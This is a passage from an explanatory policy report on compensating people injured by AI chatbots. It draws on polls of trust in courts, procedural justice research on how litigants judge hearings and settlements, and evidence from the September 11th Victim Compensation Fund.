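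The researchers propose making careless companies and careless users each liable for the victim's full compensation, so that a victim could collect everything from the company if the user had no money. They acknowledge that this would not help when the blame shifts only to the victim. A no-fault scheme would pay Ellen without deducting anything for her share of the blame, but it would not blame the company either.

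### Confidence in courts

Public confidence in courts is fairly low. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,001 adults from June 1 to 15, found that 27% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court, 20% in large technology companies, and 17% in the criminal justice system.

Neither institution would try Ellen's case, however. Opinions of the Supreme Court also depend heavily on party. In the June survey, 52% of Republicans had high confidence in the Court, against 12% of Democrats. In July a record 61% of adults disapproved of its performance, mostly because Republican approval had dropped, according to Semafor's *Republicans drive SCOTUS approval to new low, poll finds* (2026). Americans have more confidence in state courts, which hear most injury cases. In March 2025, 53% expressed confidence in their own state's courts, down from 62% in 2006.

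| Institution | Share expressing confidence | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Courts in the respondent's own state | 53% | National survey, March 2025 |
| Supreme Court | 27% | Gallup, June 2026 |
| Large technology companies | 20% | Gallup, June 2026 |
| Congress | 9% | Gallup, June 2026 |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | 5% | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |

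The surveys used different questions and scales, so only large gaps in the table mean much, such as the one between state courts and everything else. A scheme that barred lawsuits would move AI injury claims out of the most trusted institution in the table. Congress, which would probably have to create the scheme, is near the bottom. The scheme might still earn trust, since people don't always judge an agency by the legislature that set it up.

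General confidence in courts also differs from satisfaction among people who have used them. Many people who win their cases still criticize the process, according to NCSC's *Dispelling three myths about public trust in the courts*, which discusses national polling from 2025.

### Nobody offered respondents a fund

None of these polls asked people to choose between suing an AI company and claiming from a compensation fund, so the 79% figure does not show whether people would accept a fund.

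The Argument's poll groups together everyone who said the company should definitely be liable, but these respondents may want different things. One might want the company to pay for the damage, and would be content with a fund that charged AI developers a levy. Another might want the company's executives to answer questions under oath, and would see the same fund as a way for them to avoid doing so.

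The alternative respondents have in mind also matters. In an earlier survey that Toscano and Stone cite, Americans supported families' right to sue AI companies over harm to a child by nine to one. The alternative was presumably no right to sue and nothing in its place. Together with the 8% who would put all responsibility on users, this is good evidence that a liability shield without a compensation fund would be unpopular. It is much weaker evidence against a fund that paid every injured child's family within months, and weaker still against one that also left the family free to sue.

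The questions on liability didn't mention its downsides either. The Argument's article, which favours liability, concedes that companies might respond by stopping their chatbots from giving medical advice, even though chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to the emergency room. Some of the 79% might hesitate if they heard that first, or if they knew how long lawsuits take.

Many of these opinions may also be loosely held. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who rarely think about AI policy have probably never considered how the law should compensate someone like Ellen. They may first form an opinion of a compensation scheme from a news story about one family's claim.

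## Why do people care how a claim is decided as well as what it pays?

Polls have yet to test an AI compensation fund, but psychologists have spent about fifty years studying how people judge the way disputes are decided. Procedural justice is how fair people think a process is, apart from what they receive from it. Distributive justice is how fair they think the result is, including in comparison with what others received. The two judgments usually go together, but many people who lose still consider the hearing fair.

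If only the result mattered, it would be easy to defend a scheme that paid Ellen within months.

### Control over the process, or a place in the group

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a legal scholar, began this work in the 1970s with mock trials. *Suppose It's Not True* (Hensler, 2002) describes an early one, in which students played defendants in a criminal case. Some chose their own lawyer, who presented evidence for them to a judge. For others, a single lawyer presented the evidence for both sides, which is closer to how many European courts work. The students who had their own lawyer were more satisfied and thought the trial was fairer, whether the judge found them innocent or guilty.

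Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control. Process control is a party's influence over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, and decision control is power over the outcome. People who bargain keep both, while people who go to trial keep process control and leave the decision to someone else. In a later experiment, students preferred to present their own evidence and let a neutral third party decide. Thibaut and Walker thought people saw this as the best way to get a result that matched the evidence. On their account, people care about process because it affects what they get.

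One experiment is hard to fit into that account. *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field by MacCoun (2005), describes how Allan Lind and two colleagues had students do a simulated job in which the experimenter set the workload. The first group had no say. The second group heard a demanding proposal and gave their opinions, and the experimenter then lowered the target. The experimenter told the third group that the target was final, but still invited and listened to their comments before repeating the original decision. The second group gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps partly because they ended up with less work. But the third group also rated the process as fairer than the first group did, even though they knew their comments could not change the target.

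Lind and Tom Tyler, another psychologist, had proposed a different explanation in 1988. People depend on groups and have to give those in authority some power over them, which leaves them open to neglect or exploitation. They therefore watch how an official treats them for signs of whether they count as full members of the group. Tyler and Lind later singled out three such signs: whether the official is neutral, has trustworthy motives, and treats people with respect. Together with voice, the chance to tell one's side to a decision-maker who listens, these make four elements that a claims office might or might not provide.

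- Voice. Ellen can tell the caseworker what happened, in person or by phone, before the caseworker decides. A text box on a form is a poor substitute because she can't tell whether anyone read it.
- Neutrality. The caseworker applies the same schedule to everyone and explains how. If the AI companies that paid the levy also chose the medical adviser, Ellen would have good reason to doubt this.
- Respect. Staff return her calls, are polite, and treat the loss of her hand as a serious thing to have happened to someone.
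- Trustworthy motives. Ellen believes that the caseworker is trying to get her what the rules allow, and isn't trying to save the fund money.

Lind later suggested a third reason why process matters. Most people can't tell whether $230,000 is the right amount for a stroke, so they use the fairness of the process as a shortcut for judging the award. In laboratory studies, having a voice mattered less to participants who knew what others had received. A published schedule gives claimants that information, so a hearing might matter less to them than to a litigant who has no other awards to compare. But claimants who think the scheduled awards are too low can also see exactly how low they are.

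Hensler is unsure which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. If people value process mainly because it improves results, generous payments in a compensation scheme could make up for a minimal procedure. But if they value it as a sign of their standing, a year of unanswered emails would still leave them feeling insulted, even if a large cheque followed.

Process also seems to matter most to people who get bad results, a pattern Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found across 45 studies. In an AI scheme, those people are the claimants it turns down. Ellen could easily be one of them, since cause is the weak point of her claim.

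### What 286 injury litigants told RAND

The most relevant field evidence comes from RAND, a nonprofit research institute. In *Perception of Justice*, Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1989) interviewed 286 plaintiffs and defendants in fairly small personal injury suits: 122 in Fairfax County, Virginia, 90 in Prince George's County, Maryland, and 74 in Bucks County, Pennsylvania.

Hensler, who worked on the study, explains that the three courts handled cases differently when the lawyers couldn't settle. One held a trial, usually within six months. Another first required arbitration, in which three outsiders heard both sides and gave a decision that either side could reject in favour of a trial. The third had a backlog of up to three years and required a settlement conference with a judge a month before trial. Within a year of the end of a case, the researchers held half-hour phone interviews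 with people who had been through one of these procedures and others who had settled privately.

Litigants rated trials and arbitration hearings as the fairest procedures. They thought private settlement less fair than either, and settlement conferences came last.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1990) concludes that litigants preferred trials and arbitration to private settlement, apparently because they thought a hearing treated their case with more respect. Litigants' ratings of their experience had little to do with the size of the award, the cost, the delay, or their gender, race or income. They gave higher ratings when they felt they had some control over the process, thought the decision-maker had been careful, thorough and unbiased, felt they had been treated with dignity, and trusted their own lawyer.

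Litigants found trials easier to understand than arbitration or settlement conferences. Defendants liked the chance to clear their names in public, even when they lost. Litigants had little interest in informal or simplified procedures, and neither formality nor privacy affected how fair they thought the process was. They liked arbitration because it was dignified and careful, even though the panel held only a brief hearing in a small jury room and sent its decision in writing, without reasons.

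The settlement conferences did badly because the court almost always kept the litigants out. They sat in the corridor wondering what was going on while their lawyers talked to the judge, and sometimes didn't believe what their lawyers told them afterwards.

These were small cases, but *Arbitrating High-Stakes Cases* (Lind, 1990) found that litigants judged fairness in much the same way in a federal court in North Carolina that used arbitration for much larger claims. A more serious limitation is that the RAND researchers could not assign litigants to procedures at random. They tried to correct for this by comparing each procedure with private settlement, but people who hold out for a trial may already like trials more than other litigants do.

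The study also excluded anyone whose case a judge had thrown out. Guthrie (2002), in *Procedural Justice Research and the Paucity of Trials*, similarly complains that researchers across the field had learned a good deal about how people rate trials but little about how they rate the motions that may decide up to 35% of federal cases. People might rate a claims office favorably compared with losing on a motion, but nobody had measured this.

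### Why New Jersey drivers stopped settling

In 1985, New Jersey began sending car-injury suits worth up to $15,000 to compulsory arbitration because it had a backlog of civil cases. Either side could reject the result and go to trial. Officials expected short, informal hearings to replace trials and save time, but cases took longer.

*Alternative Adjudication* (MacCoun, Lind and colleagues, 1988) examined more than 1,000 suits, some filed in 1983, before a programme of hearings began, and some in 1985. Fewer than 5% of cases had gone to trial before the programme, so the hearings mainly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% to 45%. Litigants most often said they had gone to a hearing to tell their side of the story, and both plaintiffs and defendants rated this as more important than winning or saving money.

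MacCoun concludes that litigants chose hearings because they offered something a private settlement couldn't. That is probably right but incomplete, because the programme was compulsory and any case that hadn't settled went to a hearing automatically. Some lawyers may have stopped negotiating early because a cheap hearing would give them a neutral estimate of what the case was worth. One side or the other also appealed in more than half of the arbitrated cases, though few of these appeals led to a trial.

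This result is a problem for people who support AI compensation schemes for their speed and low cost. If a scheme offers hearings, many claimants will probably want one, and New Jersey's cases took longer with no measurable saving in lawyers' fees. Ball estimates that the vaccine programme gets 85% of its spending to victims, which would be hard to match in an AI scheme with a hearing in every second case. A scheme without hearings can stay cheap, but it doesn't offer what litigants said they most wanted.

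### Preferences before and after

Shestowsky (2014), in *The Psychology of Procedural Preference*, notes that most earlier studies either asked students about imaginary disputes or asked real litigants for their opinions only after their cases had ended. Shestowsky instead surveyed litigants in California, Oregon and Utah courts soon after their cases were filed. According to Resolution Systems Institute, a nonprofit that studies court programmes, almost 500 litigants in various kinds of civil case read descriptions of procedures and rated how attractive each was on a nine-point scale.

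They preferred mediation (in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach their own agreement), trial by a judge, and negotiation between lawyers with the clients present. They liked arbitration least, whether or not it was binding. Injury litigants liked jury trials more than people with property disputes did.

The low rating for arbitration may differ from the RAND result because RAND asked people who had been through arbitration. In a 1999 study that MacCoun cites, Tyler, Lind and a colleague found that people choose the procedure they expect to get them the best result, but afterwards judge it by how they were treated. Arbitration may just sound worse to people who haven't used it. The same could be true of a compensation scheme, so a poll taken before anyone had used it might understate how well claimants would like it.

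Shack (2020), in *The Effect of Attendance on Litigant Perceptions of Fairness*, reports on Shestowsky's follow-up, in which 335 of the litigants also gave an interview within three weeks of the end of their case. Those who had attended a mediation or negotiation rated it as fairer than those who had attended a trial or arbitration rated theirs, which is nearly the opposite of the RAND ranking. Litigants who attended a trial or arbitration also rated it as less fair than did litigants whose lawyers had gone without them. Expectations mattered too. People who had liked the idea of a procedure beforehand rated it lower if they attended than if they stayed away, and those who had disliked the idea rated it higher if they attended. Shestowsky suggests that some lawyers may promise clients more than a hearing can deliver.

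Settlement has probably changed since the 1980s. Welsh and Shestowsky's *Lawyers' Client-Inclusive Negotiations* used the same data and found that clients took part in nearly 50% of the lawyers' negotiations, although some of these clients were lawyers themselves. Litigants had rated negotiation with clients present well above negotiation without them, so a plaintiff who settles today may get some of the voice that RAND's litigants could get only from a hearing. Trials are also much rarer now, and the few disputes that reach one may be unusually bitter.

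This research suggests that people dislike being excluded from the process that decides their case, but none of it supports always ranking courts above the alternatives.

### Would a claims office count as a hearing?

The case for compensation schemes is stronger here than their critics tend to admit. The litigants RAND studied were as positive about a brief hearing in a spare jury room as about a full trial, and an AI compensation scheme could easily offer such a hearing. Hollander-Blumoff argues in *Just Negotiation* that fair treatment also makes people more willing to accept and keep to agreements that lawyers negotiate without a judge. If so, people can feel fairly treated without going to court.

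By contrast, a scheme in which Ellen fills in a form and waits would leave her in much the same position as the litigants in the corridor, guessing at what a stranger was saying about her. Most of the evidence would count against that scheme, but little of it against one that gave her half an hour with a neutral panel that had read her file.

But arbitration in the courts RAND studied and in New Jersey had two features that many proposed schemes would lack. The first was a defendant, so the arbitrators heard both sides and decided between them. A no-fault scheme has no other side to hear. Hensler cites interviews from the 1980s in which Sally Merry and Susan Silbey found that, by the time people file a lawsuit, they want vindication, or want someone to uncover the truth and declare the other party wrong. A no-fault panel could listen carefully to Ellen and still have no power to say anything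 about the company. Charles Vincent and two colleagues surveyed people suing over medical injuries and concluded that a no-fault system "would not address all patients' concerns". These patients also wanted honesty and an assurance that someone had learned from the mistake.

The litigants could also reject the arbitrators' decision and ask for a trial. Few went to trial, but having the option may have made the hearing easier to accept. An exclusive remedy removes that option, and these studies don't show whether litigants would have liked arbitration as much if it had been their only chance. Researchers have since asked injured workers and people paid by the September 11 fund about fairness, and both groups are much closer to being real users of a scheme.

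How people are treated can also affect whether they sue. MacCoun reviews a survey of 996 workers who had lost their jobs, in which the way an employer handled the dismissal was a better predictor of whether the worker brought a claim than the amount of money at stake. If an AI compensation scheme still allowed lawsuits, rude or careless staff could lead claimants to sue.

### Satisfied with very little

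Some scholars find this research troubling because, if people care so much about courtesy and a chance to speak, an institution can give them those things in place of money or a fair result. Critics call this "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see that a system works against them. Craig Haney raised the objection in a 1991 essay, *Let Them Eat Due Process*.

MacCoun, who has done some of this research, tells two stories that support the critics. In one, a plaintiff's lawyer had agreed to a settlement but worried that the client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story, and she then accepted the settlement. In the other, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers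 would contest the company's decisions.

An AI scheme could do the same. Suppose it trains its caseworkers well, gives every claimant a hearing and then cuts its payments by a third. If claimants were like RAND's litigants, whose ratings had little to do with how much they received, their satisfaction scores might hardly change. Lind and his colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their workload experiment. If being heard makes a process seem fairer even to people who have been told their opinion can't matter, an official who hides that fact could probably make it seem fairer still.

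One reply is that it is somewhat arrogant to tell satisfied people that they are wrong. *What Do 'Lay' People Know About Justice* (Irvine, 2020), a small Scottish study of people who had taken small claims to mediation, found that they reasoned about justice in rich and complex ways. Someone who accepts a modest payment may have thought carefully about the alternatives. MacCoun adds that many psychologists regard accepting what one can't change as a sign of good mental health.

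Respectful treatment also has less influence on people who don't identify with the wider group that the official represents, and it may have less on people who feel sure they know the right answer. In a study by Linda Skitka and a colleague, people who were given independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair no matter how well the court had conducted the trial.

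The most useful reply is that researchers can compare what claimants believe about a process with what it actually does. MacCoun also wants them to pay more attention to why officials choose the procedures they do. Checking an AI scheme would mean publishing refusal rates and average payments next to the satisfaction scores. The same danger exists in ordinary courts, where the judge with the robe used it to get a settlement through.

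### People who only hear about the case

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who had a dispute or pretended to have one. It is much less certain whether the effects spread to the rest of the public, and no study cited here has tested this for a compensation scheme.

Some evidence hints that people care how a claim is decided even when it isn't their own. In several of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, students who only watched shared the participants' preference for a trial with a lawyer on each side. Brockner and colleagues found that when a company laid off workers, the morale and commitment of those who kept their jobs depended partly on whether managers had explained the decision and treated the departing workers with respect. But these employees knew the people involved and could have been next, while someone who reads about Ellen in a newspaper is much further removed from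 the case.

Surveys about public institutions are more relevant, but they can't easily show causation. Tyler argues that people who think an authority's procedures are fair come to see it as legitimate and therefore accept its decisions. James Gibson used a 1987 national survey to argue the reverse, that people call an institution's procedures fair because they already support it. The correlation was 0.42 between fairness and legitimacy and 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that 0.05 is about what to expect if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, because 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. MacCoun thinks the influence almost certainly runs in both directions. If so, a new AI scheme has a problem, because few Americans trust the government on AI, and that distrust could lead many to see the scheme's procedures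 as unfair.

In a 1993 experiment by Jeffery Mondak, reading that the Supreme Court was scrupulous in its procedures had no effect on how legitimate people thought the Court was. MacCoun finds this unpersuasive because Mondak could only describe the Court's behaviour, not change it. That weakness makes the experiment more relevant to a compensation scheme, though, because most people will never file a claim and will only be told that the scheme is fair. Opinions about a new agency might be easier to change than opinions about the already famous Supreme Court, but the result is a reason not to rely on treating claimants well to reassure everyone else.

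The public also has a mistaken idea of what a scheme would replace. In a 2017 survey that Welsh and Shestowsky cite, only about a fifth of respondents knew that civil jury trials had become less common, while 41% thought the number had stayed the same and 38% thought it had risen. MacCoun and Tyler found in 1988 that people considered a traditional jury fairer and more accurate than a judge alone in criminal cases, though they were happy with something quicker for a minor offence such as shoplifting. If people feel the same about civil claims, they might not mind a claims office deciding a dispute over a wrong refund from a chatbot, but would object if it decided a claim over a death. Most of the lawsuits a scheme replaced would have ended in a settlement or a dismissal, but many people would believe that the scheme had taken those cases away from a jury.

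## Did people paid by the 9/11 fund feel that justice was done?

Survey respondents who were paid by the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund were fairly satisfied with how its staff treated them, but less satisfied with the amounts they received. Many also disliked giving up a lawsuit that might have held someone accountable for the deaths. Ellen would face a similar choice under an AI fund that required her to waive her right to sue.

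### How the fund worked

Congress passed the law creating the fund within eleven days of the attacks. Ackerman (2005), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund*, calls the fund an afterthought. Congress mainly wanted to rescue the airlines, partly by capping the total that victims could win from them in court at about $6 billion. Trial lawyers and congressional Democrats argued that Congress couldn't limit victims' rights without giving them something in return, so congressional staff added a no-fault fund paid for by the Treasury.

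The law left most of the details to one official, the special master. The attorney general gave the job to Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had designed payment programmes for other mass injury claims. Feinberg worked unpaid, wrote the detailed rules with the Justice Department, and decided claims under them. No court could review his decisions, and the law set no limit on what he could spend. Janet Cooper Alexander reports in *Procedural Design and Terror Victim Compensation* that the government expected the fund to cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues report in *Final Report of the Special Master* that it paid about twice that, to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured.

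The waiver covered the airlines and every other defendant except the terrorists, as Government Executive's *Lives in the Balance* (2003) explains.

For each death, the fund first estimated what the victim would have earned over a normal working life, minus taxes and the victim's own expenses. The standard formula ignored income above $231,000 a year, which only 2% of Americans exceeded, though Feinberg often made exceptions. The fund then added a flat $250,000 for the death and $100,000 for the spouse and for each dependent, and subtracted life insurance and similar payments from other sources.

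Suppose two men each left a wife and two children, and the fund put each man's lost earnings at $1.5 million. Adding $250,000 for the death and $100,000 each for the wife and children brings each family's award to $2.05 million before deductions. The fund deducted life insurance, so if one man had a $600,000 policy and the other had none, the first family would receive $1.45 million and the second the full amount. Across all claims, these deductions reduced payments by 29% and saved the Treasury $2.9 billion.

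*Negotiating the September 11 Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (Feinberg, 2005) reports that payments for a death ranged from $500,000 to $7.1 million, with a median of $1.8 million. Payments for an injury ranged from $500 for a broken finger to about $8.7 million for a woman with third-degree burns over 85% of her body. Feinberg says he lowered the formula's highest figures, some of them $10 million or more, and raised the lowest.

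Claimants could choose to have a hearing, and Feinberg, the special master, held more than 900 himself. They testified under oath and could bring relatives and experts, and nobody cross-examined them. One widow played him a song that Bruce Springsteen had recorded about her husband, and a widower insisted on playing a recording of his wife's last phone call. The hearings gave claimants a voice, which research on procedural justice has found that people value, and could change the size of a payment. But Congress had forbidden Feinberg to consider who was liable, so families got no finding on whether an airline was at fault.

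### Why 97% took the money

Feinberg and colleagues call the fund an unqualified success and point out that 97% of the families of the dead joined it. But for a long time it looked likely to fail. According to Tyler and Thorisdottir (2003), in *A Psychological Perspective on Compensation for Harm*, fewer than ten of about 3,000 eligible families had filed a complete application by June 2002. By that September, more families had signed up to sue than to claim from the fund. Nearly half of the claims arrived in the last month of the two-year filing period, according to Craig (2008), in *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse*.

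Families who delayed filing weren't necessarily reluctant to use the fund. Some told reporters they weren't emotionally ready to turn a death into a calculation, and others found the thirty-page form too complicated. About ten families never filed or sued, and Feinberg thought grief had paralysed them. But many families who waited were also deciding whether to sue, and suing looked like a bad option.

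Congress had made it harder to sue by capping damages and sending every case to a single court. *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (Silsby, 2008) reports that few lawyers would take the cases of people who wanted to sue, and that some of these people were angry that the system was pushing them into the fund. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, recalls telling families that they would get nothing in court, and that if by some chance they won, they would wait ten years and give 40% of the money to their lawyers. According to the ABA Journal, a bereaved mother named Kminek consulted two leading plaintiffs' lawyers in Chicago, who advised her to use the fund. She was paid fairly quickly and found some closure, but knows she will never get the information she wanted about the events that led to her daughter's death.

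The 97% also counts families rather than individuals, because only one claim could be filed for each person who died. A family that disagreed about applying but still filed is counted the same as one that agreed. Elizabeth Alderman, whose son was killed, recalled in Marketplace's *Victims fund can't match loss* (2006) that there was disagreement over whether to apply, and that she had wanted accountability.

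A family could think the fund was better than a capped lawsuit and still resent having to choose between them, so someone had to ask families to find out whether many did.

### What claimants told researchers

Gillian Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Southern California, surveyed and interviewed more than 150 people who were injured in the attacks or lost a family member. Craig reports that more than half of those who joined the fund said the decision was difficult. The main reason for joining was to avoid the emotional distress of a lawsuit. People also mentioned quicker payment, closure, and a feeling that a lawsuit wouldn't achieve what they wanted.

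Some recipients thought the payments were unfair. Others objected that nobody would be held accountable without a lawsuit, or felt that the money was meant to keep families quiet. One person told Hadfield that a lawsuit would have exposed things the government wanted hidden, and added, "I'm not buying that they were generous."

In *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008), Hadfield concludes that people saw themselves as giving up information about what had happened, a public finding about who was responsible, and a part in making sure that something changed as a result. For many, the fund was "a capitulation to reality", as Hadfield puts it in a passage quoted in the blog post *When families lose a loved one* (Mediator Blah Blah, 2008). This was especially true of women with children, the poor and the injured, who needed money immediately. A waiver is hardest on people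 who need the money too much to refuse it, as Ellen would, because she can't work and has $90,000 in medical bills.

Hadfield also found that only 25% of respondents thought the terrorists bore more than half of the responsibility for the deaths. The others placed much of it on airline security firms, the intelligence agencies and President George W. Bush. A New York jury similarly divided the blame in a later trial over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, assigning 68% of the fault to the Port Authority, the public body that owned the buildings, and 32% to the bombers.

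Hadfield found some respondents through other victims and relatives, and people who still felt strongly about the decision were probably more likely to take part. The share of all claimants who found the decision difficult may therefore be lower than in the study. The study also provides little evidence about the people who sued, because Hadfield reached only ten of them, too few for statistical analysis.

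In *Perceptions of Procedural and Distributive Justice*, Bornstein and Poser surveyed 71 people who had filed claims with the fund. They found that claimants were reasonably satisfied with its procedures, including how impartial and respectful its representatives were, but less satisfied with the results. Claimants objected to some families receiving more than others, and to the deductions for life insurance and other payments. The sample was only about 1% of the people the fund paid, and it left out anyone angry enough to sue.

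These findings are compatible with Hadfield's because the two studies measured different things. A claimant could like the hearing officer, resent the insurance deduction, and still wish an airline executive had been made to testify.

Respectful treatment didn't stop complaints about money, perhaps partly because the fund was open about its awards. Unlike most people who settle a lawsuit, the families could compare awards. Feinberg posted sample awards on the fund's website, and a backlash followed, according to FindLaw's *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund*. Families of high earners thought the formula cheated them, while families of people who earned less felt the larger awards insulted the memory of their own dead. An AI scheme with a published schedule would invite the same comparisons, though probably with less bitterness if it didn't put a price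 on lives.

### Suing as a citizen

Hadfield's main argument, which goes beyond what claimants felt, is that suing is a way of taking part in government. Regulators, prosecutors and legislators usually choose which failures to investigate, and they may ignore one because it is embarrassing or expensive. A plaintiff can seek discovery without their permission. Hadfield's example, which Silsby quotes, is a New Jersey housewife forcing the head of American Airlines to answer for her husband's death. On this view, a fund that pays people to stay out of court takes away part of their role as citizens, even if it pays more than a jury would have.

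This argument about democracy doesn't depend on most victims wanting to sue, but it explains why some of them found the choice insulting. Feinberg describes the law's message as being that a lawsuit is "not worth it", which makes sense if a lawsuit is only a way to get money. Someone who wanted to find out, for example, why the doors to a stairwell were locked would feel that nobody had understood why they wanted to sue.

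Readers of the blog post on Mediator Blah Blah reasonably objected that nobody owes it to their fellow citizens to litigate, and that there will always be enough trials to satisfy the public's interest in them. Hadfield agreed that victims have no such duty, but said the loss comes from discouraging or shutting out people who do want to go to court.

That reply seems right. One widow's decision to take the money does the public very little harm, since others can still bring out the facts. But if a scheme turns nearly everyone away from court, there may be nobody left to do so.

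The other objection came from Michael Webster, a civil litigator, who wrote that courts give winning plaintiffs money but no information or reasons. This understates what plaintiffs can learn through discovery, but what happened to the families who sued partly supports his claim.

### What the lawsuits produced

Feinberg met each of the roughly eighty people who were suing over a death. Some told him they wanted to make flying safer. He replied that a lawsuit wouldn't do that, and that even if it would, they could "let the other seventy-nine people litigate". The advice may have been kind, but if everyone had followed it, no lawsuit would have continued.

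Others said they wanted to know what had really happened and who was responsible. Feinberg told them that national security would keep them from finding out in court, and that the 9/11 Commission and the congressional intelligence committees existed to answer such questions. This is his strongest argument, because a public inquiry can review secret documents that a private plaintiff never will, and it publishes what it finds.

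But families who joined the fund had to give up their lawsuits before they could read the report that was supposed to make lawsuits unnecessary. The deadline for joining was December 22, 2003, and the commission, which had begun its hearings that March, did not publish its report until 2004. Silsby adds that the congressional investigation looked only at the government's failure to prevent the attacks, and left out poorly enforced fire codes, faulty rescue equipment and lapses in airport security. Those were the failures for which a private company or a building owner might have had to answer.

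The families who sued got some of the information that Feinberg had said they wouldn't. They collected many internal documents and depositions, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Judge in 9/11 suits feels no regret*. But no jury saw them, because none of the cases went to trial. By March 2008, all but six of about 100 cases had settled.

In practice, a family that joined the fund gave up a probable settlement, a private look at the evidence, and a very small chance of a public verdict. This is a smaller loss than Hadfield's respondents described. It might have been larger if more people had sued, because defendants can settle with a few dozen plaintiffs more easily than with a few thousand.

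### What people wrote to the government

Hadfield asked people about the choice between suing and claiming from the fund, so it isn't surprising that they talked about accountability. Hensler (2003), in *Money Talks*, studied public comments on the fund's rules, where nobody had prompted people to discuss it. The Justice Department had invited the comments and received more than 12,000. Hensler and several assistants coded a random sample of 635, then added 263 more from people who had lost someone in the attacks.

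In their comments, bereaved people wrote mostly about money. Two thirds mentioned the deductions for insurance and similar payments, and almost all of them opposed the deductions. Around half argued that the fund should follow tort law, under which a family recovers what the victim would have earned, regardless of what other families get. Fewer than 10% wrote about whether the government, the airlines or anyone else was responsible for the deaths. Fewer than 5% of all the comments concerned procedure, such as the limited right to a hearing or the lack of an appeal.

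Hensler infers from the comments that the people who wanted tort principles cared more about larger payments than about a day in court. The sample is good, and the finding is a useful warning against assuming that every victim wants a trial. But the department had asked about payment rules, and it couldn't make the fund consider blame because Congress had already ruled that out. People who planned to sue also had little reason to help improve the fund. The comments therefore show what people wanted from a payment, but not how much they minded giving up a lawsuit.

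They also show that people saw the sums as a measure of the victims' worth. One parent quoted in the article didn't care about being paid, but wanted the government to award everyone a trillion dollars as proof that the victim had been worth it. Hensler thinks that by putting a figure on each death, the government seemed to be ranking the dead.

About half of the comments came from people with no connection to the attacks, and these are some of the only evidence of how the wider public saw the fund. Most of these people wrote about who should be eligible, and few wrote about whether the airlines had been treated too leniently. People asked why September 11 victims should be paid when victims of other attacks were not in only about 5% of all comments, but the complaint was serious for those it affected. Kathleen Treanor, whose four-year-old daughter died in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing,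 eventually sued over it. She wanted to know why a New York stockbroker's widow should get millions and a poor farmer's family in Oklahoma nothing. People who write to the Justice Department aren't typical of the public, and no one seems to have polled the wider public on whether the fund had let anyone escape blame.

A version of Treanor's question would apply to an AI scheme. If Ellen had stopped her blood thinner because of a badly written leaflet, she would have had the same stroke but no fund to claim from.

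### The suspicion of hush money

The psychologists Tyler and Thorisdottir, writing while the fund was still open, expected it to leave people dissatisfied. They argue that people accept money for an accident fairly readily, but if they think someone has done wrong, they first want an apology or a public reckoning. Offering money instead looks like an attempt to avoid one.

The article also argues that people usually assume whoever pays compensation feels responsible. So when the government paid victims and limited what the airlines could owe, it encouraged the suspicion that the government or the airlines had something to hide. People could wonder why innocent airlines needed protection from a court. The article concludes that the fund could easily look like "hush money", even if there was nothing to hide.

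Hadfield later found this suspicion in interviews with real claimants, which supports the argument well. The article's other criticisms hold up less well. It fairly complains that the fund had no clear principle for deciding who deserved what, since the formula mixed lost earnings, equal sums for suffering and a deduction that resembled a means test. But it also says that families had no right to a hearing and no means of appeal. That was true of the statute, but the fund's rules gave claimants a hearing and an internal review. These rules probably help explain why Bornstein and Poser found people reasonably content with the procedure.

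Tyler and Thorisdottir propose running a full inquiry alongside the fund, so that people could accept money without giving up the search for answers. Nobody can test this proposal on the September 11 case, because the commission started late. But an AI scheme could easily adopt it, and it would address the complaint that hearings and generous payments did not resolve.

### What an AI fund would lack

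Ackerman thinks people should judge the fund by its limited aims, which were to pay victims promptly and to spare the airlines and New York City a flood of lawsuits. By that standard it did remarkably well. *Compensation for the Victims of September 11* similarly notes that the fund, unlike a reparations programme, was not set up to bring justice to victims. Both are reasonable ways to judge Feinberg, but they are less helpful to anyone deciding whether to copy the fund. Ackerman doubts that anyone will, because the circumstances were so unusual.

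The most important difference is who did the harm. The main wrongdoers on September 11 were outsiders. Most of the public's anger went to them, and the country went to war to find the ones who had survived. An airline that let a hijacker through security could look like a victim too. Ellen's stroke had no such outside attacker, so if the company that made the chatbot doesn't answer for it, nobody will. That is why a waiver would probably cause more resentment than it did in 2003. The September 11 comparison fits better when a criminal has used an AI system to hurt people, since the criminal would get much of the blame.

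The funding would also differ. The Treasury paid whatever the 9/11 fund cost, and people still complained about awards that averaged $2 million per death. A levy on AI developers would have a limit, and the companies would lobby to keep it low. Ellen's award was $230,000. If her scheme copied the deduction rule and her health insurer had already paid $80,000 of her bills, she would get $150,000. One advantage of a levy is that the industry would pay instead of the taxpayer. Some people might see that as a kind of accountability, although a careless company would pay on the same terms as a careful one.

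The September 11 fund also rarely had to decide whether the attacks had caused a death, whereas an AI scheme would often reject people for lack of proof that AI had harmed them. The September 11 studies provide almost no evidence of how rejected claimants feel.

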